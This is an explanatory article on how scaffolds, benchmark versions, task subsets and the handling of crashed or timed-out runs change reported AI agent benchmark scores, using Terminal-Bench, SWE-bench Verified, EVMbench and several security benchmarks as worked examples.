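# How scaffolds, task selection and subset size change reported results of AI agent benchmarks

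## What an agent benchmark score measures

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that run commands, edit files or send transactions as well as answer questions. Evaluators run an agent on every task, a grader marks each attempt, and the result is a percentage. That percentage depends on the language model, the software that runs it, the choice of tasks and the number of tasks, though companies and news reports usually credit it to the model.

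A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that sends it a prompt, reads the reply, carries out any action specified in the reply, and sends back the result. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the program stops it. This program is called the *scaffold*. Many sources call it a harness, which causes some confusion because "harness" can also mean the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls the first the agent harness and the second the evaluation harness.

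### One task from prompt to grade

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents work at a computer's command line. In one task, which the evaluation company Vals AI gives as an example in its *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the agent must train a small text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 MB, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent can't access, and be saved to a file at a stated location.

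According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each Terminal-Bench task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment with the necessary files), a suite of tests, and a reference solution. The reference solution is included to show that the task can be done.

Suppose the agent runs in Terminus 2, the scaffold that the benchmark's team wrote. Terminus 2 puts the instruction into a longer prompt that requires replies in a fixed format, with an analysis, a plan, the commands to run, and a field for whether the task is complete. The model's first reply might include a command to list the files in the data folder. Terminus 2 runs it in the container and returns the output. Later replies might clean the reviews, train a classifier and check its size. If it comes to 400 MB, the model can shrink it and try again. A reply in a broken format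 uses up a turn, since Terminus 2 sends a warning and repeats the query. A time limit applies throughout. At the end the grader runs the tests, and the agent must pass all of them to get any credit, so even an excellent classifier gets none if it is over the size limit at 151 MB.

Each attempt at a task is a *trial*. Graders normally score the state of the environment after the trial. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, and the grader checks the database for the reservation.

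An *agent configuration* is one model in one scaffold with one set of settings, such as the reasoning effort (how much text the model may generate for itself before it answers) and the limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A *task set* is the exact list of tasks, in an exact version, on which evaluators compute a score. A task set that is part of a larger benchmark is a *subset*. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of fixing reported bugs in Python software, consists of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected from SWE-bench. A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks agent configurations by score, although readers tend to look only at the model names.

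### The score as an average

In most cases the score is a plain mean over tasks:

S = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

Here n is the number of tasks (the *denominator*) and xᵢ is the result on task i. Under pass-or-fail grading, xᵢ is 1 or 0, and S is the share of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 have 89 tasks, so each task is worth about 1.1 percentage points. Other benchmarks give partial credit, so xᵢ can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

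The same configuration can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next because model outputs vary. Evaluators therefore often run several trials per task and take xᵢ as their average. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study that runs several models in several scaffolds, uses four trials per task, and the standard command for Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs five, or 445 in total. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an agent that solves every task half of the time both score 50%, so a buyer who needs reliability can't tell them apart from the average alone.

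In the formula, xᵢ is short for xᵢ(M, H, c), the result on task i of model M in scaffold H with settings c. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scaffold affects this result. At each step t the agent has a state sₜ, meaning everything that has happened so far plus any stored memory. The model receives only f(sₜ), the part of the state that the scaffold puts into the prompt, and uses it to produce the next action. The scaffold then interprets the action, executes it, filters what comes back, and updates the state. It also determines when to retry, when to compress a history that has grown too long, and when to stop.

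Small choices at any of these points can change the same model's score on a task from 1 to 0. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a tool call with a stray comma. A strict scaffold records a failed call, while a permissive one repairs the comma and continues. Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a long task whose history no longer fits in the prompt. If the scaffold drops the oldest messages, the model may lose an observation it needed and fail a task it would have solved with a scaffold that retrieves old messages on demand.

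Settings also affect the score, including which company hosts the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosting companies, and some of the companies returned errors or cut-off answers. Epoch AI counted the errors as failures in that experiment, so part of the drop in score came from the hosting.

### Several correct scores for one model

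Published Terminal-Bench results for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, differ in scaffold and benchmark version. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 lists the model twice, once with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold and once with Terminus 2. Vals AI ran it on version 2.0 and later on version 2.1, according to its *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

| Evaluator | Version | Scaffold | GPT-5.5's score |
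|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 2.1 | Codex CLI | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |
| Vals AI | 2.0 | Terminus 2 | 73.20% |
| Vals AI | 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 76.40% |
| Vals AI | 2.1 | Codex | 57.30% |

The top three rows of the table give GPT-5.5 scores of 83, 78 and 73 on Terminal-Bench, each from a proper source. The first two results used different scaffolds. The second and third came from different evaluators and used different versions of the task set. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, including one whose instructions asked for one database language while its tests expected another, so an agent could fail even if it followed the instructions exactly.

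The fourth row helps split that second gap. Vals AI scored 76.40% on the repaired tasks, 3.2 points above its earlier figure and 1.8 below the Terminal-Bench team's. The team reports a margin of ±2.4 points for its score, so the remaining 1.8 points could easily be chance.

The last row is harder to explain. Both evaluators name Codex as the scaffold and 2.1 as the version, yet their results differ by 26 points, or about 23 tasks. Vals AI does not explain the low figure. Its Codex runs averaged 3 minutes 22 seconds, against 7 minutes 7 seconds in Terminus 2, which may point to a different setting or to runs that ended early. A more general reason to expect such gaps is that some agent tools set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can neither see nor correct, as Epoch AI's *terminal bench* warns. A scaffold's name therefore specifies H only loosely and c hardly at all.

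Zhang and colleagues observe that people read a single score of this kind as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress, or a property of the agent. They consider only the last reading well defined. The formula seems to support this view, since S depends on M, H and c, and a single number cannot separate the effects of the three. The formula does not show whether the model or the scaffold matters more in practice, which is an empirical question.

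### Detection and exploitation in security benchmarks

In security benchmarks, "success" can mean either finding a flaw or exploiting it. The main example below is EVMbench, which tests agents on smart contracts and is named after the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system that runs them. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money according to their code. Anyone can send them a transaction, and if a flaw lets an attacker withdraw other people's funds, the loss is usually immediate and irreversible.

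OpenAI released EVMbench in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the benchmark draws on 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, most of them open contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. The count differs between versions, and the re-evaluation below used 120. Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026), adds that every task comes with an answer key, which shows that the task is solvable.

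The benchmark has three modes. In Detect, the agent reads a project's code and writes an audit report. In Patch, it edits the code to remove the flaws. The project's original tests must still pass, and attacks that used to work must fail. In Exploit, the agent tries to drain funds from contracts on a private, local copy of the blockchain software.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) describes how Detect is graded. For each known vulnerability, a second language model, GPT-5, receives the original description and the agent's report, and judges yes or no whether the report identifies that vulnerability. The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of known vulnerabilities that receive a yes. The unit i in the formula is now a single vulnerability, so a project with six known vulnerabilities counts six times as much as a project with one.

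Recall does not account for false alarms. Suppose a project has four known flaws. An agent that reports four problems, two of them real, scores 50%. Another that reports two hundred, including three of the known flaws, scores 75%, though auditors would not want such a list. EVMbench does not penalise the extra 197 because, according to OpenAI, the grader cannot reliably tell whether an item missing from the human auditors' list is a false alarm or a real flaw they overlooked. The judge can also make mistakes, though Peng and colleagues found few when they gave it deliberately wrong reports.

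Exploit tasks need no judge, because a program replays the agent's transactions on a clean copy of the chain and checks whether the money moved. The *exploit rate* can be the share of tasks the agent passes or the share of available points it earns, so readers need the scoring rule to interpret it. In the version that Peng and colleagues ran, 16 tasks contain 24 vulnerabilities, each worth one point, with partial credit for the fraction of the target funds drained. Suppose an agent fully succeeds on eight tasks with one vulnerability each and drains half the funds in two more such tasks. It earns 9 of 24 points, or 37.5%, but passes 8 of 16 tasks, or 50%.

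EVMbench's detection score covers all 120 vulnerabilities, while its exploitation score covers only a curated selection. Peng and colleagues cite best published results of 45.6% for detection and 72.2% for exploitation. Because the two scores cover different sets of vulnerabilities, the gap between them is little evidence that agents can exploit flaws they cannot find.

### Which model is better, and how much a model can do

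People use leaderboards to judge which of two models is better and how well a model can perform at its best, but they can rarely judge both from the same score. To compare models A and B, the evaluator should hold the scaffold H and settings c fixed and compare S(A, H, c) with S(B, H, c). This is a *locked-scaffold comparison*, which Zhu and colleagues liken to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wing shapes in the same air flow without trying to reproduce real flight. A model's best performance is the maximum of S(M, H, c) over every scaffold and setting anyone might try. Nobody can test them all, so a published score is a lower bound on that maximum, leaving aside luck and cheating, and a score from a plain scaffold may be well below it.

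Evaluators use different setups to compare models and to measure complete systems. The original version of Terminus, Terminal-Bench's agent, was deliberately simple so that it would not favour one company's models. SWE-bench has one leaderboard for complete systems of any design and another, "Bash Only", on which every model runs in the same minimal agent. Epoch AI says that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing frontier capability requires the leading products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It also warns that tuning the scaffold separately for each model risks fitting the scaffold to the test.

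Which of two models scores higher can depend on the scaffolds they run in. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI scores 83.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scores 83.1%. When both models run in the same scaffold, Terminus 2, Claude Fable 5 leads 80.4% to 78.2%. Neither gap is large relative to the error margins of about two points on each score, so the results suggest the models are close.

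EVMbench mostly ran each model in its own maker's scaffold, with Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex CLI. This is a reasonable way to look for the most that current agents can do, but a weak way to rank models, because a Claude model's lead over a GPT model might come from Claude Code rather than the model. This is one of Peng and colleagues' main complaints.

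## Checking whether two scores cover the same tasks

Before asking whether the model or the scaffold explains a gap between two scores, a reader should check that both scores average over the same tasks. Scores reported under the same benchmark name often don't. The reader should check, in order, the benchmark version, the list of tasks the evaluator planned to run, any tasks the evaluator then dropped, and how the evaluator handled runs that crashed or timed out. This mostly involves reading footnotes and redoing a few divisions.

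### The benchmark version

EVMbench's published numbers changed within weeks of its release. An early news report, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, gave 120 vulnerabilities and a 72% exploit rate for the best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex. The security company Cantina reported the same rate more precisely, as 72.2%, and counted 24 vulnerabilities in the exploit tasks. OpenAI's announcement now lists 117 vulnerabilities and a top exploit score of 71.0%. It still has its original date, 18 February 2026, and no changelog.

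The score could have dropped without any change in the agent if OpenAI had removed one exploit item that GPT-5.3-Codex had fully solved. With partial credit, that would take the score from 17.33 points out of 24 (72.2%) to 16.33 out of 23 (71.0%).

Other published figures also changed, which is consistent with this. In its coverage of the release, The Paypers, a payments news site, reported a score of 31.9% for the older model GPT-5, and OpenAI now reports 33.3%. EVMbench's developers also ran an experiment in which they gave agents *hints*, information about a vulnerability that an unaided agent would have to find. Peng and colleagues quote two sets of numbers for that experiment and note that there are two slightly different versions of the EVMbench paper.

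| Exploit result | One version | Fits | Other version | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% | 17⅓ of 24 | 71.0% | 16⅓ of 23 |
| GPT-5 | 31.9% | 7⅔ of 24 | 33.3% | 7⅔ of 23 |
| Hint experiment, no hints | 62.5% | 15 of 24 | 65.2% | 15 of 23 |
| Hint experiment, fullest hints | 95.8% | 23 of 24 | 95.7% | 22 of 23 |

The removal of an item is an inference from rounded percentages, and OpenAI's announcement does not confirm it. But it is somewhat unlikely that all four pairs would fit by chance.

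The table also has one score going down while another goes up. If an agent scores S on n items, removing an item on which it scored x changes its score by

(S − x) / (n − 1)

so an agent loses from the removal of an item it solved and gains from the removal of an item it failed. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 1.2 points and GPT-5 gained 1.4. The gap between them shrank from 40.3 points to 37.7, probably without a new run of either agent. That hardly matters for two agents so far apart, but it could easily swap two agents that were a point apart.

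Old versions also stay in use. In April 2026 the security company Nethermind reported that its tool had found 67% of EVMbench's vulnerabilities. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) gives the total as 120, so the tool found about 80. If the current version has the same vulnerabilities minus three, the tool's score on it is somewhere between 77 of 117 (65.8%) and 80 of 117 (68.4%), depending on how many of the three it had found.

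A changelog would make this kind of checking unnecessary. Epoch AI keeps one on its page for SWE-bench Verified. In the entry for 12 February 2026, it reports a major upgrade of the scaffold, the environments and the token limits, released as version 2.0.0, and warns that scores rose significantly. Later entries describe smaller fixes that Epoch AI does not expect to affect existing scores. Readers can therefore tell that an Epoch AI score from January 2026 should not be compared with one from March.

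### Disputed items in EVMbench

Benchmarks sometimes change because an answer key was wrong. Twelve days after EVMbench's release, the auditing company OpenZeppelin published a review of part of the benchmark's answer key. The review covered only audits dated after August 2025, because models were least likely to have seen those in training. OpenZeppelin (2026) concluded that four vulnerabilities labelled high-severity are invalid because the described attacks do not work. All four come from audits of Tempo, a blockchain for payments.

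One of the four concerns a subtraction in the code that closes a payment channel. According to the answer key, an attacker can push the result below zero, which makes it wrap around to an enormous value and lets the attacker drain the deposit. OpenZeppelin replies that the contract uses a version of the programming language Solidity that cancels the whole transaction when such a subtraction goes below zero. Another item describes an attacker who reuses a signed payment voucher from one Tempo network on a different one. The signature covers the network's identity, so the second network would reject the voucher.

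OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest, since it sells audits and the same post advertises its forthcoming work on AI security. But its objections concern what specific lines of code do, and anyone who reads Solidity can check them.

OpenZeppelin also argues that four bad items are enough to reorder a leaderboard. Results from Peng and colleagues on the 120-item version partly support this. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found 57 vulnerabilities, or 47.5% of the full list. Without the four disputed items, its score would be between 53 of 116 (45.7%) and 57 of 116 (49.1%), depending on how many of the four it had found. It would still rank first, since the runner-up found only 45. The next two agents found 43 and 42, so the order of second to fourth place could well change.

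We don't know why OpenAI revised the benchmark. The timing allows for this review to have been the reason, as Peng and colleagues were already quoting some of the revised figures in March. But the total fell by three, while OpenZeppelin disputed four, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention the review and still describes the Tempo scenarios as part of the benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex had also solved the exploit item that appears to have been removed, which would be unexpected if the vulnerability could not be exploited.

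### The list of tasks

Two evaluators can use the same version of a benchmark and still run different tasks from it. Sometimes a single word in the name marks the difference. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard uses a random 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, so a score cited without the word "Mini" will appear to cover all 500.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also cover different tasks. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the agent must break into a system to obtain a hidden piece of text. The full benchmark has 40 tasks, according to Cybench's site. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results, explains that the company runs only 35 of them because of infrastructure constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score means that it solved all 35 in every one of 30 trials. That score can fairly be compared with Claude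 Opus 4.5's 89%, which covers the same 35 challenges. A score from Cybench's own leaderboard covers five more, which may be unusually awkward to run.

CyberGym, a larger security benchmark with 1,507 tasks, has a more extreme mismatch. Tech Jacks Solutions compares Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1% on the full benchmark with an earlier best of 22.0% for GPT-5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable because GPT-5's score covers only 300 tasks. The newer model is very probably much better, but the ratio of the two scores, 3.8, does not measure how much better, because the 300 tasks may be easier or harder than the rest.

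Scores reported as SWE-bench Verified have used at least four different task lists. Epoch AI gives the counts as 477 tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5, 489 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all 500 for later Anthropic models, and 484 in its own evaluations. Epoch AI also amended the tests of one task, so its 484 are not quite a subset of the original 500. The lists still overlap heavily. Any 477 and any 489 of the same 500 tasks must share at least 466, which limits how much the mismatch can affect a comparison, and a reader can calculate that limit.

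### Bounds for dropped tasks

OpenAI tested its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes these as a fixed subset that the company had validated on its own infrastructure, and Epoch AI attributes the omission of the other 23 to infrastructure problems. Suppose a model solves 429 of the 477, or 89.9%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 85.8% (429 of 500), if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, to 90.4% (452 of 500), if it solved them all.

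In general, if a model earns s points on the tasks the evaluator ran, and k tasks out of n are missing, then

s/n ≤ full score ≤ (s + k)/n

The bounds are always k/n apart, here 4.6 points, whatever the model's score, but where the reported score falls between them varies. For a model near 90%, the lower bound is 4.1 points below the reported score and the upper bound is 0.5 above it, because failing all the missing tasks would lower the score much more than solving them all would raise it.

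OpenAI has published the lower bound in one case. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% with 23 tasks omitted, and *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the score falls to 52.1% if those tasks count as failures. The upper bound, which OpenAI leaves out, is about 56.7%. A footnote names the 23 tasks, which is more useful than the bounds because anyone with task-by-task results for another model can drop the same 23 and compare the two models on the same tasks.

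The bounds are worst cases, and the real effect is usually much smaller. The 16 tasks Epoch AI excludes could in theory move a score by 3.2 points, but it found that leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's public leaderboard score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Epoch AI also found that at least one earlier leaderboard run had solved 11 of the 16, so they are not all impossible. One model is limited evidence, but it suggests that a score shouldn't be rejected just because a footnote says some tasks were dropped.

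A few missing tasks can change a ranking when the scores are close. In Vals AI's archived results for SWE-bench Verified, from September 2026, the top three models score 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The upper and lower bounds for a score on 477 tasks are 4.6 points apart, more than five times the gap between first and third place. The missing tasks can't change the order of GPT-4.1 and its predecessor GPT-4o, which are 21 points apart on the same OpenAI list.

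Bounds are too wide to be useful when most of the benchmark is missing. GPT-5 scored 22.0% on 300 CyberGym tasks, which is 66 successes, and 1,207 tasks were not run. Its score on the full benchmark could in principle be anywhere from 4.4% to 84.5%, a range that includes Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1%. The top of that range is implausible, but ruling it out requires knowing how the 300 tasks were chosen. A random sample, like the 50 tasks in Princeton HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified, allows an estimate of the full score with a margin of error.

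### Runs that crash or time out

Evaluators who use the same task list can still get different denominators, because some runs produce no result. This happens when the container crashes, the model's host returns an error, or the time runs out. The evaluator can count these runs as failures, repeat them, or leave them out of the average.

Leaving out attempts that produce no patch (a proposed change to the code) usually raises the score. For its models before o3-mini, OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold called Agentless, with five attempts per task, and averaged only over the attempts that produced a non-empty patch. A task counted as failed if all five attempts were empty. Suppose two attempts are empty and two of the other three pass the tests. The task scores 2 out of 3, or 67%, under this rule, but 2 out of 5, or 40%, if empty patches count as failures. For o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini,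 OpenAI changed both the scaffold and the rule, and averaged over four attempts per task. Comparing o3 with a model from before o3-mini on this benchmark therefore means comparing scores produced with different scaffolds and different rules.

Peng and colleagues' results on 22 real attacks from early 2026 show how the rule can decide a ranking. In this part of the study, the agents had to find the one vulnerability behind each attack. Some runs had no grade because of container timeouts or grading failures, and Peng and colleagues divided each agent's successes by its number of graded incidents. In the table, "high" and "low" are reasoning-effort settings.

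| Agent | Published score | Missing runs as failures | Missing runs as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13/20 = 65.0% | 59.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (high) | 13/22 = 59.1% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11/20 = 55.0% | 50.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (low) | 12/22 = 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven denominators may introduce some bias, but think they are unlikely to change the overall ranking. Counting missing runs as failures over all 22 incidents changes it in two places. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranks first by almost 6 points, ties with GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort because both found the same number of vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls behind GPT-5.3-Codex at low effort, which found one more. The published order may still be right, since Claude Opus 4.6 does no worse than a tie under any assumption about its two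 missing runs.

In their main detection results, on EVMbench itself, the same researchers use the opposite rule and divide every score by the full 120 vulnerabilities, even for configurations that timed out on some projects. Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, completed only 35 of the 40 projects and took third place with 43 vulnerabilities, or 35.8%. The five projects it didn't complete contain at least five vulnerabilities, so finding all of them would have raised its total to at least 48, or 40%, above the second-place agent's 37.5%. When Peng and colleagues asked agents to exploit the 22 incidents as well as find them, they also counted every run that hit the six-hour limit without a profitable attack as a failure.

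Each of these choices is defensible, but the choice should depend on why the result is missing. If the agent ran out of time under a limit that was part of the task, it failed. If the evaluator's grader broke, the agent wasn't at fault and the evaluator should repeat the run. Epoch AI normally does this for errors on its public benchmark hub, clearing them before it reports a score. In the incident results, Peng and colleagues combine timeouts and grading failures into one count of missing runs, so a reader can't tell which rule would have been fairer to Claude Opus 4.6.

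### Re-scoring on the shared tasks

When two scores cover different tasks, the usual remedy is to rescore both agents on only the tasks where both have a valid result. This requires task-by-task results but no new runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* gives a result for each of 8 models on each of 40 tasks, so anyone could compute scores on any subset of those tasks, including Anthropic's 35 if its list were known.

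Totals alone are not enough to compare two models scored on different sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort share 20 incidents, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of them. GPT-5.3-Codex found 13 of all 22, so it found 13, 12 or 11 of the shared 20, depending on how many it found of the two that Claude Opus 4.6 is missing. On the shared incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 therefore either ties or leads by 5 or 10 percentage points. Peng and colleagues have released their data, which should make it possible to determine which.

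The list of shared tasks shrinks as more agents are compared. The eight agents in the incident test have seven missing results in total. If each falls on a different incident, only 15 of the 22 incidents have results for all eight agents, and a single incident then changes an agent's score by almost 7 percentage points. Comparing the agents two at a time keeps more of the data, but the task list then differs slightly from pair to pair.

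A more serious problem is that a task's absence is usually related to how the agent would have done on it. When an evaluator drops the same tasks for every model because they won't run on its machines, the comparison between those models stays fair, but it covers only the remaining tasks, which may differ from the full set in difficulty or kind. For example, seven of the 23 tasks OpenAI dropped for GPT-4.1 come from the plotting library Matplotlib, so a model that is unusually good or bad at Matplotlib's code would get a slightly different score than on the full set.

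When the agent affects which tasks are missing, re-scoring on the shared tasks can produce the wrong winner. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Agent A solves 72 of the easy tasks and times out on every hard one. Agent B solves 68 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones. If the evaluator discards the timeouts, only the 80 easy tasks are shared, and A wins by 90% to 85%. On the full benchmark, with timeouts counted as failures, B wins by 78% to 72%. Restricting the comparison to shared tasks removed the hard tasks, where A was weak. The bounds do show that the winner is uncertain in this case, since A's score on the full list could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, a range that includes B's 78%.

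## How the choice of tasks raises or lowers a score

The mix of tasks in a benchmark affects its scores even when every agent runs every task. A larger share of hard tasks lowers scores, and if one agent is relatively strong on hard tasks, the mix can also change which agent ranks first.

Suppose we sort the tasks into kinds, such as easy, medium and hard. If wₖ is the share of tasks that are of kind k, and pₖ is an agent's success rate on that kind, its overall score is

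S = Σ wₖ pₖ

The rates pₖ depend on the agent configuration, while the shares wₖ depend only on the benchmark. Changing the shares can move the same agent's score anywhere between its lowest and highest rates.

The mix of tasks has little effect on a score when an agent solves each group of tasks at a similar rate. This is now nearly the case for SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI groups its tasks by how long a human developer would need, with 194 tasks under 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and 3 longer still. Claude Opus 5 solves 98%, 97%, 90% and 100% of the tasks in these groups, respectively, or about 97% overall. If the three larger groups had equal weight and the smallest had none, its score would still be 95%.

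### A close ranking in CyberChainBench

The weights matter more on harder benchmarks. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 541 real attacks on smart contracts. It drew them from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of 690 programs that re-create past attacks, after dropping duplicates and incidents that could not be resolved.

In the detection task, the agent receives a contract's address and a point in the blockchain's history. It has to name the function that needs fixing and choose the type of flaw from a list of five. It gets credit only if both answers match the key, so the task, unlike EVMbench, doesn't need a language model to judge a report. In the exploit task, the agent receives the function and the type of flaw and has to write a working attack. A third task, patching, covers only 94 of the cases.

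GPT-5.4 rated each case's difficulty from a reference exploit. Easy cases need an attack that takes under 30 minutes to write, medium cases up to two hours, and hard cases longer. The table gives the detection results for the two best configurations, with counts inferred from the published percentages.

| Difficulty | Cases | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
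| Easy | 213 | 92 (43.2%) | 94 (44.1%) |
| Medium | 255 | 89 (34.9%) | 94 (36.9%) |
| Hard | 61 | 17 (27.9%) | 12 (19.7%) |
| No class | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 541 | 203 (37.5%) | 201 (37.2%) |

Gemini has the higher rate on both easy and medium cases, so it would lead on any mix of those two. GPT-5.5 is well ahead on hard cases and leads overall, but there are too few hard cases to explain its overall lead. Huang and colleagues report that the 541 cases are 42% easy, 47% medium and 11% hard. With those weights, the formula gives Gemini 38.0% and GPT-5.5 37.6%, the reverse of their reported order.

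The class sizes in the table resolve this. With these sizes, every published detection percentage for the ten configurations tested corresponds to a whole number of cases, but the sizes add up to only 529 of the 541 cases. The other 12 apparently have no difficulty class in the results. The stated 42% fits if those 12 count as easy. Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 200 to 198 on the cases with a class, but GPT-5.5 leads overall because it solved five of the other 12 and Gemini solved only one.

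A gap of two cases in 541 is far too small to show which agent is better. The scaffolds also differ, so this is not a comparison of the models alone.

The example does show how easily a filter can change a ranking. Hard cases make up 11.5% of those with a difficulty class. If the ratio of easy to medium cases stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would take the lead once the hard share passed about 15%, which would require around 25 more hard cases. The patching subset already exceeds that share. Huang and colleagues kept only contracts that their owners can upgrade and that have both published source code and past legitimate transactions to replay as a test. None of these conditions concerns difficulty, but the published percentages imply that the subset has 31 easy, 43 medium and 18 hard cases, so nearly 20% of those with a class are hard. If both agents kept their detection rates for each class, GPT-5.5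 would lead on this subset by 36.3% to 35.9%.

The kinds of task in the formula can also be types of flaw. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 250 tasks that required finding and repairing flaws in a software project. The top four agents scored between 64.2% and 67.1%. GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall but ranked first in three of the ten types of flaw, as many as the overall winner, Claude Opus 5.5. A benchmark limited to those three types would have ranked GPT-6 Astra first. However, each type has only 17 to 40 tasks, so some of these leads are probably due to chance.

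### Selection rules and their direction

Benchmark developers seldom choose the weights directly. The weights mostly follow from rules about which tasks to keep.

Many security benchmarks concentrate on memory errors in C and C++ because standard tools detect them automatically, which lets a program grade the tasks. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, CyberGym's tasks all come from C and C++ projects and from a Google service that finds bugs by feeding programs large amounts of unusual input. Flaws in login or access rules rarely crash a program, so this kind of benchmark misses them. Results on CWE-bench, which covers both kinds of flaw, suggest that selecting tasks this way raises scores. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 75.0% of its attempts on C and C++ tasks, against 67.1% on all tasks. The two hardest classes, where no agent reaches 60%, are authentication and the handling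 of untrusted requests.

**Tasks with a working exploit.** Keeping only tasks with a working exploit removes doubtful answer keys, such as the four EVMbench items that OpenZeppelin disputed. It also removes real flaws that nobody has managed to exploit, which are probably harder to find, so it likely raises detection scores. Some developers also leave out attacks judged to be beyond the agent's capabilities. SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts from DeFiHackLabs, and safety-research's *SCONE-bench* explains that three models voted on which attacks to exclude for this reason, such as those that used stolen private keys. The exclusion is sensible, since an agent can't tell from reading code that someone has stolen a key. But the exploit rate then covers only attacks an agent might manage, and the rate across all attacks would be lower.

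Benchmarks built from known exploits also tend to contain no safe contracts. CyberChainBench's detection prompt tells the agent that the contract has a confirmed vulnerability, which a human auditor wouldn't know in advance. The benchmark doesn't penalize an agent that would report a flaw in every safe contract.

Keeping only tasks that run reliably raises scores if the dropped tasks are harder. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai et al., 2026) collected crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and kept those that could be reproduced within five attempts. The dropped crashes probably include many timing bugs, which appear only when two processes happen to run in a particular order and which human developers also find hard to fix. The effect on scores is difficult to check because a grader can't easily tell whether an unreliable crash is fixed or just didn't happen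 this time.

Selecting only tasks that earlier models failed lowers scores, often on purpose, to keep a benchmark useful as models improve. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, keeps only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. The company Turing keeps only security tasks that leading models pass at most 25% of the time when given four tries.

The rule lowers scores most for the models used for the filtering. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and a developer keeps the 50 that it happened to fail. Its score on those 50 is 0% in the original run but would be about 50% in a new one. Reporting the original run would make the next model look like a large advance. Even with new runs, models outside the pool have an advantage, because the filter selects for the particular weaknesses of the models in it. That advantage may be small.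 *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a set of questions about Taiwan selected with a pool of seven models, includes a test that leaves models out of the pool. The ranking stayed the same, and the bias for mid-ranked models was within 3%. Those questions had short answers, and the results could differ for agent tasks.

Models fail some tasks because the tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. A "hard" subset made from these tasks would therefore consist mainly of flawed ones.

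**Tasks without known flaws.** Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had a language model inspect tasks for flaws, together with recordings of agents attempting them. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores by almost ten points on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. The ranking also depended on how strict the filter was. The coding agent Warp, originally 11th on SWE-bench Verified, rises seven places if all flagged tasks are removed but falls four if only those with major flaws are.

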